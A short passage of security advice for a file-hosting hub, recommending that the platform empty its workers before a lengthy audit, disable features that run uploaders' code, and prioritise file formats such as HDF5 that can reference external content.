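The platform should empty the workers before it starts the audit, because emptying them takes days, whereas a thorough audit may take months and will probably miss something. If the platform already knows of a feature that runs uploaders' code, it should turn that feature off the same day.

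The third step takes the most work, because it may require rewriting existing software that reads from and writes to the hub directly. A platform can start with the formats that give files the most ways to refer to anything outside themselves, such as HDF5, and handle plain text and Parquet later.
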